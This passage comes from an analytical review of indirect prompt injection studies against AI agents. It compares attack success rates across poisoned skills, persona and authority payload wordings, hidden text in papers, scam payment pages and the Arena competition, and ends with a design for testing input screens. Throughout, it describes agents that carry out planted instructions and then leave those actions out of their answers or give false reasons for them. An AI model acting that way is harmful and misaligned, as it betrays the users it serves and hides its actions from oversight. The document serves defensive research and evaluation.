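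The rules that forbid the payloads' actions may also be more ambiguous than the researchers intended. The published rule for the backup payload bans transfers to unapproved destinations but doesn't say which destinations are approved. The skill describes the attacker's server as "our central server", so an agent that believed this could upload the file and think it was obeying the rule. Some of the remaining 30% could reflect misplaced trust rather than disregard for the rule. Testing a rule that named the server as unapproved would distinguish the two.

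A planted sentence's influence also depends on where it is placed. Schmotz and colleagues tested three models with an extra planted sentence in the skill's short description, which the agent's software loads into the system prompt. Under a forbidding rule, the extra sentence raised the average ASR from 26.1% to 43.7%, close to the same models' 46.8% with neither the rule nor the extra sentence.

Language models did much better when they only had to judge the skill. When asked for a yes-or-no recommendation, seven models approved 88% to 99% of clean skills and 4% to 35% of poisoned ones. But when a rule authorised the planted action, Opus and Sonnet still approved none of the skills, and the most permissive model approved 68%. The judges were better at noticing something suspicious than at deciding whether it was allowed.

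### Conspicuous wording can work better

A test can isolate the effect of wording only if it keeps the attacker's goal and the payload's position the same. Rashidi (2026) did this in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, using 20 scenarios in which an agent looks things up for a user, for example in a calendar or a set of files. The output of the first tool the agent is expected to call contains the payload, an instruction to take an extra action, such as forwarding data to an outside address. An attack succeeds only if the attacker's target, such as that address, appears in an action the agent takes.

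GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, faced each scenario with four wordings.

| Framing | How the payload presents its request | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain note that adds a step | 5 (25%) |
| Helpful | A step that would make the answer more complete | 11 (55%) |
| Authority | An urgent order from a system or administrator | 12 (60%) |
| Persona | A new operating mode in which the agent has this duty | 15 (75%) |

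Rashidi reports no statistically significant pairwise differences, but compared each of the other framings only with authority. The widest gap is between persona and neutral, a pair Rashidi did not test. Fisher's exact test, which Rashidi used for the other comparisons, gives a *p*-value of about 0.004 for that gap, and it remains significant after a correction for all six possible pairs. The *p*-value is approximate because the test assumes the two sets of trials are independent, but they share the same 20 scenarios. Still, the wording probably mattered for this model.

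GPT-4o-mini obeyed the more obvious payload three times as often as the plain note, the opposite of what the section's question suggests. That payload announces that the agent has entered a new mode, which is a familiar type of attack and would look strange to anyone who read it in a calendar. One explanation is that this persona payload is also more forceful than the plain note, because it requires the action before the agent replies. All four framings are explicit instructions, so the study can't show how often the agent would obey an implied request.

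These results may not carry over to newer models. Rashidi also ran the authority version on Claude Haiku 4.5, which never complied. In nine of the 20 scenarios it called no tools, so it never received the payload. It called at least one tool in the other eleven, and zero successful attacks out of eleven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%.

The same distinction explains most of the paper's main finding. When Rashidi moved the authority payload from the first tool's output to the second, GPT-4o-mini's ASR fell from 60% to 20%, and at the third it was 10%. But the agent often stopped after one tool call because it already had its answer. By Rashidi's count, it reached the payload in 18 scenarios at the first position and only seven at each of the next two. It complied in 12 of the 18 (67%), then in four of seven (57%) and two of seven (29%). Compliance among agents that reached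 the payload may really decline, but the numbers are too small to establish that.

Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool's output would have prevented 12 of the 18 successful attacks across all positions. That is true of these scenarios, where a single lookup often answers the question, but an agent that has to read ten emails before acting would encounter later payloads much more often.

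In five scenarios, no injection succeeded at any position. Rashidi notes that the payloads in these scenarios were mostly instructions to take destructive or highly privileged actions, which safety training may suppress more than sending an email. If so, a study that compared obvious instructions to delete files with stealthy instructions to send a message would find lower compliance with the obvious ones, even if the wording had no effect.

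### Hidden text in papers and a school quiz

Tests of AI-assisted peer review have found high rates of compliance with hidden text. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 experiments on papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, and instructions near the start of a paper had more influence. Assodigitale's *Università di Torino* gives a success rate of up to 99% for the same group's tests, possibly referring to the most successful condition. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) planted equivalent instructions in four languages in about 500 accepted papers and also found substantial changes in review scores.

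The 78% and 86% rates can't be attributed to hiding the instructions, because there are no rates for visible versions to compare them with. The same instructions might have worked just as well in ordinary black type. Writing a more favourable review also departs much less from the user's request than sending money to a stranger does.

Authors can influence AI reviewers without hiding anything or giving any instruction. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded abstracts without changing the science. The most effective version succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised acceptance ratings on a ten-point scale by 1.31 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The rewording is stealthy because human readers and filters can't easily tell it from normal editing.

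The studies used different models and papers and counted success differently, so the gap between 38% and roughly 80% doesn't mean that hidden commands are twice as effective as visible rewording. A hidden command succeeds if the chatbot follows it, whereas visible rewording contains no instruction and succeeds only if the reviewer forms a better opinion of the paper.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with a maths quiz in which all the injected text is hidden in the same place. Howard made two PDFs that look identical when printed, each showing five problems and an optional challenge. One also has undisplayed text that software can extract. This text contains several requests aimed at AI systems, including one for the model to identify itself, and an ordinary sixth algebra problem. Claude and Codex each received both files, in separate sessions,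 with a request to prepare a complete answer sheet.

Neither assistant followed the AI-directed requests, but both solved the sixth problem. Both also noted that the problem was missing from the printed page, so they solved it knowing it was hidden. Solving it is close to what the user asked for, and an assistant that included it and explained where it came from was arguably being helpful. Howard is concerned that a document's author was able to add to the task without the user's knowledge.

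Howard ran each assistant only once per file, and warns that this can't give a failure rate. But within a single file, the assistants ignored requests that looked like injections and accepted one that looked like part of the assignment. The stealthier wording worked better here, the opposite of the pattern in Rashidi's tests, but the two kinds of request also had different goals, and one was harmless.

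### Payments on a scam site

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a test on two fraudulent websites. One imitates the documentation for a Python library and uses hidden text and structured data to tell agents that they need a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse and make payments in a sandbox, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

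That is 15% of the models, not a 15% chance that a given agent will pay. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model. The page shows human visitors the same payment options, so an agent that received only the visible text might have paid too. Running the agent on a copy of the page without the hidden text would have shown how much that text contributed.

The other site imitates DeBank, a tool for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contains hidden text describing it as the authentic site. Zscaler asked the models which sites to trust. When the real site was among the sources, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. When there were other sources but not the real site, only GPT-5.4 accepted it, and when the fake was the only source, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Zscaler concludes that the effect depends heavily on context. This is sensible, because a genuine page gives the model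 something to check against, but the evidence is a difference between zero and one model out of 26.

### Attacks visible on the screen

Visible payloads can also work against agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) put readable malicious instructions into interactive copies of five popular kinds of site, with 306 test cases. On some platforms, agents with control of a whole computer followed the instructions up to 51% of the time, and agents confined to a browser followed them up to 100% of the time.

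These are maximum rates for models from 2025. Newer models resist fixed payloads much better in some tests, including Chen and colleagues' trial on 1,024 tasks. But the agents in that trial read web pages as text, so it doesn't measure how much screen-based agents have improved.

### Which results can be compared?

The table lists what each study changed and what it kept the same. If a study changed several things at once, its results can't show which change caused a difference.

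| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Models | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues, payload kind | Goal, wording, skill and task | Coding tool for each model | 8 | Obvious 38%, contextual 41% |
| Schmotz and colleagues, rules | Rule in the agent's instructions | Contextual payloads and tasks | 11 | No rule 42%, forbidden 30%, approved 48% |
| Rashidi, framing | Wording | Goal, scenario and position | GPT-4o-mini | 25% to 75% |
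| Rashidi, depth | Position in the tool sequence | Goal, scenario and framing | GPT-4o-mini | 60%, 20%, 10%, 0%, 0% |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Chatbot, placement and injection strategy | Instructions hidden from readers | ChatGPT, Gemini | 78%, 86% |
| Gal | Visible wording of the abstract | Scientific content | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini | About 38% for the strongest attack |
| Howard | Kind of request | PDF, hidden text layer and user request | Claude, Codex | AI-directed requests 0 of 2, extra problem 2 of 2 |
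| Zscaler, payment site | Model | Page and agent set-up | 26 | 4 of 26 models paid |
| Zscaler, DeBank site | Other sources available | Fake page | 26 | 0, 1 or 1 of 26 models |
| *VPI-Bench* | Site and agent | Payloads visible on screen | Computer and browser agents | Up to 51% and 100% |

Rashidi's framing test and the rules test in Skill-Inject are the fairest comparisons here, because the first changes only the wording and the second changes only the surrounding rule. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails are just as tightly matched, and adding a one-clause false claim of approval made unauthorised replies only slightly more common. Rashidi's depth test is also well controlled, but it mostly measures whether the agent reaches the payload. Skill-Inject's comparison of obvious and contextual payloads is the only one in the table that addresses this section's question directly, but it changes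 goal, placement and wording together.

In these results, agents don't consistently obey obvious payloads less often than stealthy ones. Recent models may have learned to reject familiar attack wording while still accepting requests that fit the task, which would explain Howard's quiz and the difference between GPT-4o-mini and Haiku in Rashidi's tests. But Haiku wasn't tested with the other framings, and the quiz had only four answer sheets, so the evidence for this is weak. The results do support the claim that the model, the action requested and the rules around it can each change compliance considerably.

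### Does hiding text from people affect the agent?

When software strips out a page's formatting, as it did with Saxton's council page, the model can't distinguish a hidden sentence from a visible one. In other set-ups, hiding a sentence could lower compliance, because the software may drop it or the markup may reveal that it was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues suspect this happened in their tests.

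None of this is a reason to expect an agent to obey a sentence more readily because people can't see it. Hiding the sentence helps the attacker by keeping people from stepping in. It also lets the attacker use blunt commands that a person would spot at once, so hidden payloads in the wild may have different success rates from visible ones because they are worded differently. To separate the effect of hiding from the effect of wording, researchers would need to put the same sentence on two copies of a page, hide it on one, and confirm that it reached the model both times.

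## When an attack succeeds, does the user see it in the agent's answer?

Users often can't see a successful attack in the agent's answer. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) ran four existing attacks on up to four models without defences and recorded 2,087 successes. In 997 of them (48%), the agent's final answer gave no sign of the attack. The share ranged from about 8% to 83% across pairs of attack and model. A language model that knew the attacker's goal judged whether each answer showed signs of the attack. Ordinary users, who don't know what to look for, might miss the attack even in some of the answers that mention it.

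### How the Arena scored an attack

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, whose 271,588 attempts supplied the earlier example of how a denominator changes an ASR. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools such as a shopping account or a home-automation system, in 15 it works on code, and in eight it operates a computer by looking at the screen. (Four of the 41 belonged to a pilot round, which the final results leave out.)

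Each scenario starts partway through a conversation. The last thing the agent receives, such as an email or a code file, has a slot for the participant's payload. The agent then has one turn and can make several tool calls before it answers.

Two judges assess the result. The tool judge is a program that checks for the harmful action, such as a specific command or click. The prompt judge is a language model that scores the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria written for that scenario. Every score has to clear a threshold of 7. The researchers chose 7 from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this data. They don't report how the results would change with a higher or lower threshold.

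Using both judges keeps some failed attacks from being counted as successes. In one scenario, a user asks for a single pack of coffee, and a note on the product page is meant to make the agent buy three. The agent bought one pack and its answer contained nothing suspicious, so the prompt judge passed the answer. The tool judge correctly rejected the attack because the agent hadn't bought the extra packs.

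*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) states that an attack counted only if the agent both performed the harmful action and hid it from the user, but this does not fit every scenario. Only 32 scenarios used both the tool judge and the prompt judge, while seven used the tool judge alone and two used the prompt judge alone.

"Hid it" can also mean several things. One published criterion requires the agent to show no suspicion of the planted instruction. Another requires it to tell the user about a destructive command but present it as routine maintenance, so the agent discloses the action and gives a false reason for it. In a third case, the user asks for a five-star review, and the attacker wants the agent to post one star and claim that it posted five. The user in the maintenance case learns that a command ran and can ask about it, while the user who requested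 the review would have to visit the page to discover the change.

### What makes up Gemini's 8.5%

The Arena's ASRs ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure combines how often the model took the harmful action with how often its answer then passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also met the answer criteria:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5%

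For the Claude models, Dziemian and colleagues report both the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of harmful actions that passed. Dividing the ASR by that share gives the rate of harmful actions.

| Model | ASR | Harmful actions whose answer passed | Attempts with the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | About 53% | About 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | About 3% |
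| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | About 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | About 2% |

Gemini's ASR is 17 times that of Opus, but Gemini took the harmful action only about eight times as often. The rest of the gap comes from their answers. In the rare cases where Opus did what the attacker wanted, its answer failed the criteria about three times out of four.

Gemini did not necessarily disclose the other 47% of its harmful actions. Some of those answers may have omitted the action and failed for another reason, such as not giving the false explanation the scenario required.

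The 53% could also be too high. Participants saw the agent's answer before deciding whether to ask for judging, and they had little reason to submit an attempt in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction but then mentioned it. If the judges scored only submissions, as the description of the competition implies, many of these attempts were never counted. The 16% would then be too low, although the product of the two figures would still be right.

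### Generous conditions and uneven effort

Participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing a payload, and they knew the exact action they had to cause, including the details of the tool call. The organisers also asked model providers to switch off any filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn.

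That seems right for an average attacker but not for a skilled one. The ASR divides successes by all attempts, including beginners' failures and early drafts of payloads that later worked. When the researchers reran 2,679 selected successes on every model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5, about five times each model's ASR in the competition. Some of those payloads had originally succeeded on the same model, which raises these rates, but an attacker can also reuse a payload that works.

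Effort was also uneven, with the 50 most active participants producing about 88% of the activity. Participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, but the organisers hid the models' names. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the number of attackers a model faced had no clear relationship to its ASR. This makes it less likely that Gemini did badly just because it attracted more attackers, but the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill or persistence.

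The smaller differences between models may be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 could reason at length before acting, while the other models had that feature turned off. Each attack also ran only once per attempt, and many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model.

Dziemian argues that even 0.5% matters because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. The concern is fair, but 0.5% is a share of attack attempts, and most inputs contain no attack. Khodayari and colleagues' survey found a known kind of prompt on about eight pages per million web addresses. An agent's exposure depends on how many people target it, which the competition couldn't measure.

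In about 44% of the attempts, the participant told the agent to act without mentioning it. Those attempts succeeded 3.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% overall, so the request evidently didn't guarantee the agent's silence. But the comparison doesn't show that the request is useless, because participants may have used it more in harder scenarios.

### Splitting the ASR into covert and overt successes

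Lee and colleagues measure disclosure more directly. They published their study in August 2026 and used 949 cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. A success is overt if the final answer reveals the attacker's task or its effects, and covert if it doesn't. The covert success rate (CSR) and overt success rate (OSR) both use all 949 cases as their denominator, so they add up to the familiar figure:

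ASR = CSR + OSR

In one example, a user asks how much she spent in March 2022. The agent looks up her transactions, sends a small payment to the attacker's account and answers that she spent $1,050. This success is covert because the answer doesn't mention the payment. In another run with the same question, the agent changes her password and mentions the change before giving the total, which makes the success overt.

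GPT-4o judged each answer based on the user's task, the attacker's goal and the final answer, without seeing the agent's tool calls. An answer counted as overt if it described an action clearly outside the user's request, called something an extra task, or mentioned a name, account or address that came from the attack and not from the user. GPT-4o was instructed to label doubtful cases covert.

To check the judge, the researchers took 500 successes, 100 from each of five attacks (including one of their own), and had Claude Haiku 4.5 and two people label them as well. The two people settled their disagreements by discussion.

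| Who labelled the 500 answers | Labelled covert |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 198 (39.6%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 214 (42.8%) |
| People | 201 (40.2%) |

For each attack, GPT-4o's count was the same as the people's or one lower, so the instruction to favour covert doesn't seem to have inflated the CSR. But these are totals, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o and the people gave an answer the same label. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled 17 overt answers as covert and 20 covert answers as overt, its total would still be only three below the people's.

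Unlike a user, the people checking the answers also knew which attack to look for. Suppose the agent in the invoice example reports that it has paid the bill and gives the attacker's account number. Under the judge's rule, this answer is overt because the number wasn't in the user's request. But few people know their supplier's account number by heart, and many would not notice that it was wrong.

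Some attacks can hardly be covert under this rule. For example, one AgentDojo goal is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, so the attack succeeds only if the recommendation appears in the answer. The user may read the recommendation without suspecting that an outsider planted it. The OSR is therefore best interpreted as the share of attacks that a user has some chance of noticing.

### Similar attack success, very different answers

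Two of the attacks show how little the ASR reveals about disclosure. The "important message" attack from AgentDojo poses as an urgent note from the user, while ChatInject imitates the markers that separate speakers in a conversation. These are the results without any defence:

| Model | Attack | ASR | Covert | Overt | Covert share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Important message | 37.62% | 29.72% | 7.90% | 79% |
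| Qwen3-235B | ChatInject | 17.07% | 8.22% | 8.85% | 48% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | Important message | 22.02% | 11.80% | 10.22% | 54% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | ChatInject | 32.14% | 2.63% | 29.51% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Important message | 19.60% | 9.80% | 9.80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatInject | 17.49% | 1.48% | 16.01% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Important message | 41.83% | 34.67% | 7.16% | 83% |

(ChatInject needs markers specific to each model, and its designers supplied none for Gemini.)

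The important message attack on Qwen and ChatInject on LLaMA had fairly similar attack success rates, at 37.62% and 32.14%, but the first produced 282 covert successes and the second only 25. Those two cases differ in both attack and model. On LLaMA alone, ChatInject succeeded more often than the important message attack but was covert far less often.

A second benchmark gave nearly the same result. Lee and colleagues ran both attacks on LLaMA in 544 cases about stealing data. ChatInject succeeded 250 times, and every success was overt. The important message attack succeeded 200 times, and 108 of those successes (54%) were covert.

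All four models date from 2024 or 2025, well before the GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that Chen and colleagues tested on live-web injections. Newer models may obey these attacks much less often, but that wouldn't show whether they mention the attack when they do obey. The Arena's 2025 models suggest that this varies between model families. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* reports the same split on three models, but it is an earlier version of the same work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

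### What the agent did last

Lee and colleagues think the agent's last steps explain much of the difference. After carrying out the attacker's task, an agent can either write its answer immediately or return to the user's task first. The answer tends to describe what the agent did last, so an agent that answers immediately usually mentions the attack, while one that returns to the user's task often leaves it out.

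In their data, 70.92% of overt successes ended with the attacker's task, and 67.70% of covert successes returned to the user's task. Converting these percentages into counts lets us calculate what share of the successful attacks with each ending were overt or covert.

| After carrying out the attack, the agent | Covert | Overt | Covert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the user's task | 675 | 317 | 68% |
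| Went straight to its answer | 322 | 773 | 29% |

So a success was more than twice as likely to be covert if the agent went back to the user's task. The association is strong, but predicting disclosure from the last step alone would be wrong about 31% of the time. In nearly a third of covert successes, the agent's last step was part of the attack, but the agent still left the attack out of its answer.

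The important message attack also accounts for 816 of the 997 covert successes, so some of the pattern may come from that attack's wording rather than from the order of the steps. Separate tables for each attack would help distinguish these explanations.

Lee and colleagues also found that they could deliberately raise the covert success rate and, for some attacks, the covert share as well.

### Does an input filter leave the covert attacks behind?

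An input filter never sees the agent's answer, but it could still change the covert share if the payloads it misses happen to be ones that agents tend to disclose or conceal. Lee and colleagues ran every attack again with ProtectAI's detector blocking any tool output that it flagged. For the important message attack, their table gives these shares:

| Model | Covert rate, no filter | Covert rate, filter | Covert share, no filter | Covert share, filter |
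|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 29.72% | 4.43% | 79% (282 of 357) | 60% (42 of 70) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 11.80% | 3.27% | 54% (112 of 209) | 62% (31 of 50) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.80% | 3.16% | 50% (93 of 186) | 45% (30 of 67) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.67% | 4.43% | 83% (329 of 397) | 74% (42 of 57) |

With filtering, the covert share fell on three models and rose on LLaMA. So few attacks got past the filter that only the drop on Qwen is clearly too large to be chance. These results provide no evidence that the attacks that get through are consistently the ones users are least likely to see.

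The filter cut the number of covert successes on all four models, by between 68% and 87%. But on three of them, most of the attacks that got through were still covert, so a user couldn't rely on the agent's answer to reveal what the filter had missed.

### Attacks that leave the user's task completed

A user might also notice an attack because the agent fails to do what she asked. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with StakeBench, a benchmark set in a simulated online shop. An attacker plants instructions in product reviews, which the agent reads while shopping for the user. The researchers tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 3,168 attacked runs, including a comparison condition in which the attacker writes directly into the user's request. With payloads in the reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) for the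 four combinations ranged from 41.67% to 68.59%.

For each run with a planted payload, a GPT-5 judge recorded whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's task. Wang and colleagues call it "stealthy parasitism" when an attack succeeds and the user's task still gets done. Someone who checks only whether the task is complete would miss such an attack.

Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about 50% of runs, and the user's task was disrupted in under 19%. The researchers don't report how often both happened in the same run. Even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, the attack succeeded and the user's task was still completed in at least about 31% of all runs. The figure could be as high as 50%.

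These averages hide large differences between the attacker's goals. Averaging the published results over the four combinations gives:

| Attacker's goal | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent buy a different product | 77% | 10% |
| Change the delivery address or another order detail | 56% | 4% |
| Make the agent post personal details publicly | 18% | 44% |
| Make the agent post order or payment details publicly | 17% | 38% |

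The clearest case of a completed task concealing an attack is an agent that buys the right product but also posts the user's home address in a review. Attempts to expose private data seldom worked, though, and agents given those payloads often failed at the shopping too. Most attacks that succeeded with little disruption involved a different product or a changed order.

Whether those users got what they wanted is debatable. In the printed rules for one product-switching attack, the user has allowed the agent to buy an alternative if the reviews recommend one, so buying the attacker's product counts as completing the task, and the agent can say openly that it followed a review. In one set of runs with a changed delivery address, the agent gave the attacker's address 83% of the time. The judge recorded no disruption at all, even though the user would have received an order confirmation but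 no parcel.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a check on whether the task was completed would miss such attacks. This is true if the check only confirms that an order went through, but comparing the delivery address with the user's saved address would catch the diverted parcels.

The accuracy of StakeBench's judge is better documented than that of the judge in the covert-success study. People labelled half of all the runs, and the judge matched their labels on individual runs 90.66% of the time for attack success and 89.74% of the time for task disruption. But StakeBench doesn't record what the agent told the user, so it can't be used to calculate a covert success rate.

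It does suggest why some attacks are hard to notice. In a smaller test, the attacker's product came either from the category the user was shopping in or from a different one. The agents bought it 71% to 79% of the time when the category matched and 28% to 31% when it didn't, so the substitutions they made most often were also the ones that would look least odd in an order summary.

In the AgentDojo results, an answer can omit the attack even when the user's task fails. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 73% of users' tasks with no attack and 40% under the important message attack. Lee and colleagues don't report how many covert successes came with a failed task, so the failure itself may have made some of those users suspicious.

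### Would a log of the agent's actions alert the user?

The software that runs an agent's tools can log every call itself. Such a log is more trustworthy than the agent's answer, because a payload that causes the model to omit a payment from the answer doesn't remove it from the log.

Dziemian and colleagues consider most logs too long for people to check. They have similar doubts about reading a model's written reasoning, which is also long and which leading providers usually don't show in full. They leave open whether automated monitoring of the reasoning, or of the model's internal states, could catch attacks that aren't visible in the answer.

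These doubts are reasonable, but the Arena didn't measure how many users would find the attack if they were given a log. The difficulty probably depends on the task. The log for the question about March spending would have two entries, a search of the transactions and a payment, and anyone who looked would wonder why the payment was there. A coding agent may run many commands for one request, so a single harmful one would be much harder to find.

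Software could read the log instead. The Arena's tool judge does something like this, but it checks for an action specified in advance. Task Shield, another defence Lee and colleagues tested, performs a more realistic check, comparing each proposed tool call with the user's task and blocking any that doesn't seem to serve it.

Against the important message attack, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 37.62% to 11.06% on Qwen and from 41.83% to 12.33% on Gemini. On LLaMA, only one attack in 949 still succeeded. Of the attacks that still succeeded on Qwen and Gemini, 91% and 94% were covert. One possible reason is that actions an automated checker accepts as part of the user's task also look too ordinary to mention in the answer. If so, a person skimming the log would tend to accept them too.

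A shorter log might help people more than a complete one. It could list only actions with outside effects, such as payments, messages and changed passwords, and leave out searches and page views. This would expose an unexpected payment, but not necessarily the diverted invoice. The user asked for that payment, and the log would show one transfer of the right amount with the supplier's name beside it. To catch the attack, the user would have to notice that the account number had changed, which would be far easier if the log showed the previous number next to the new one.

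## How should a test of an input screen be built?

A test of an input screen should report separate detection rates for explicit and implied payloads, and for payloads visible and invisible to people. The tester has to put every kind of payload on the same pages, with the same user tasks and attacker goals, and set the screen's threshold beforehand at a stated false-positive rate (FPR), so that the rates are comparable. The tester should then run an agent behind the screen, because detection rates don't measure how many attacks still succeed or how many ordinary tasks the screen interrupts.

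A test of an input screen should include labeled explicit and implied payloads, along with matched clean pages. Existing benchmarks do only part of this. WAInjectBench labels explicit and implied payloads but has no matched clean pages, while BrowseSafe++ has matched pages but very few implied payloads.

### Name the observer and build the scenarios

The observer in this test is the input screen, and the tester should state exactly what the screen reads, such as extracted text or a screenshot. The tester can load the page in a browser to check separately whether it displays the payload to people.

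Each scenario in the test combines one page, one user task and one attacker goal. In the invoice example, the page is the supplier's email, the task is to pay the invoice, and the goal is to send the money to another account. The tester writes the payload twice, once as an explicit instruction and once as an ordinary-looking sentence that implies the same change. Each version goes on two copies of the page, visible in one and hidden in the other. The scenario also includes three harmless copies of the page.

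| Copy of the page | Added text | Displayed to people? | A flag counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, visible | Explicit instruction | Yes | Detection |
| Explicit, hidden | The same instruction | No | Detection |
| Implied, visible | Sentence implying the same change | Yes | Detection |
| Implied, hidden | The same sentence | No | Detection |
| Paired control | None | – | False alarm |
| Harmless instruction | An instruction that belongs on the page | Yes | False alarm |
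| Harmless hidden text | Text with an ordinary purpose | No | False alarm |

The two visible payloads differ only in wording, so any gap between their detection rates is the effect of wording. Comparing the two explicit payloads isolates the effect of hiding, since they differ only in whether people can see them. In WAInjectBench, by contrast, wording varies partly with attack method, so their effects are harder to separate.

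An implied payload may also be a weaker attack than the explicit one it replaces. The tester can check this by running the agent on both without a screen. If the implied version never redirects the agent, little harm is done if the screen misses it, and the tester should report that result next to the detection rate.

For some implied payloads, like the sentence about new bank details, the tester can't determine the right verdict from the text alone. The tester should decide in advance whether the screen should block the email or ask the user to confirm, and score the screen against that decision.

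### Check that the payload reaches the screen and the agent

Extraction software can drop a payload before it reaches the screen or the agent, as Saxton's software did. To catch this, the tester should save the exact inputs that the screen and the agent receive in every run and search both for the payload.

If neither the screen nor the agent received the payload, the run doesn't measure detection or compliance, and the tester should report it separately as a run in which the extraction software removed the payload. If only the screen received the payload, a flag is still a correct detection, but the run shouldn't count toward the attack success rate (ASR) because the agent was never at risk.

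A payload that reaches the agent without being screened is dangerous, and this can happen when a page is too long for the screen. One detector that Chen and colleagues tested, Jev 1.13, gave no result for about 12% of HTML pages because they exceeded its length limit. The researchers calculated its scores from the remaining pages, which is reasonable for comparing models, but a screen in actual use also has to handle the other 12%. The tester should count every attacked page as a miss if the developer lets those pages through, or every clean page as a false alarm if the developer blocks them.

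### Include harmless pages that look suspicious

The paired control stops a screen from scoring well just by recognising the kind of page that attackers favour, as in BrowseSafe++.

When the payload is hidden, a control page that merely lacks it is not enough. A screen that flags every page with undisplayed text would catch every hidden payload, and it would raise no false alarms if the controls had no undisplayed text. But it would be useless on the real web, where ordinary pages contain plenty of undisplayed text, such as closed menus and image descriptions for screen readers. A control copy with harmless hidden text reveals this flaw, as long as the text is in the same part of the page as the hidden payload.

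The copy with a harmless instruction shows whether the screen flags commands in general or only malicious ones. A screen that flags any command would catch every explicit payload but also flag a notice to reset passwords. Some of the harmless instructions should contain words typical of attacks, as Li and Liu's harmless sentences do.

### Fix the threshold before scoring

A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any screen look good on one measure. The tester should set the threshold on a separate collection of clean pages and then keep it fixed. Chen and colleagues did this for their own detector, using pairs set aside from the training data. At the stricter of its two settings, the false positive rate (FPR) on the test pages was between 0.83% and 1.24%, depending on the page view. An FPR chosen on one set of pages won't carry over exactly to another,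 so the tester should report both the target FPR and the FPR on the test pages.

The test should use the same threshold for all four kinds of payload. In real use, nobody knows in advance whether the next payload will be explicit or implied, so the screen can't switch to a more sensitive setting for the implied ones.

The FPR also needs a unit, because false alarms add up over a task. At 1% per page, an agent that reads 20 clean pages has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. It is also useful to report the FPR for each kind of harmless copy, because a screen might flag none of the paired controls but half of the pages with harmless instructions.

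### Report each kind of payload separately

Suppose two screens are set to the same false positive rate. Screen A catches 95% of explicit payloads and 10% of implied ones, while Screen B catches 80% of explicit payloads and 60% of implied ones. Each screen's pooled detection rate is the average of its two rates, weighted by the share of each kind of payload in the test.

| Invented screen | Explicit | Implied | Pooled, 90% explicit and 10% implied | Pooled, 10% explicit and 90% implied |
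|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 18.5% |
| Screen B | 80% | 60% | 78% | 62% |

For Screen A on the first mix, the calculation is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%. Between the last two columns, the same screen's score falls by 68 points and the ranking changes. A company that relied on the first mix would buy Screen A, even if most of the payloads its agents met were implied.

Real test sets can be just as lopsided. A screen that caught every injection labelled explicit in BrowseSafe++ and missed all the others would have a detection rate of 96%.

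### Run the agent behind the screen

The second invented example adds an agent to Screen A. Without a screen, the agent obeys 5% of the explicit payloads and 20% of the implied ones. The screen blocks every page it flags, so an attack succeeds only if the screen misses the payload and the agent then obeys it. If those two events are independent, multiplying their rates gives the share of attacks that succeed.

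| Invented example | Explicit | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| Screen A misses | 5% | 90% |
| Agent obeys, without a screen | 5% | 20% |
| Undetected success, if independent | 0.25% | 18% |
| Undetected success, under any dependence | 0% to 5% | 10% to 20% |

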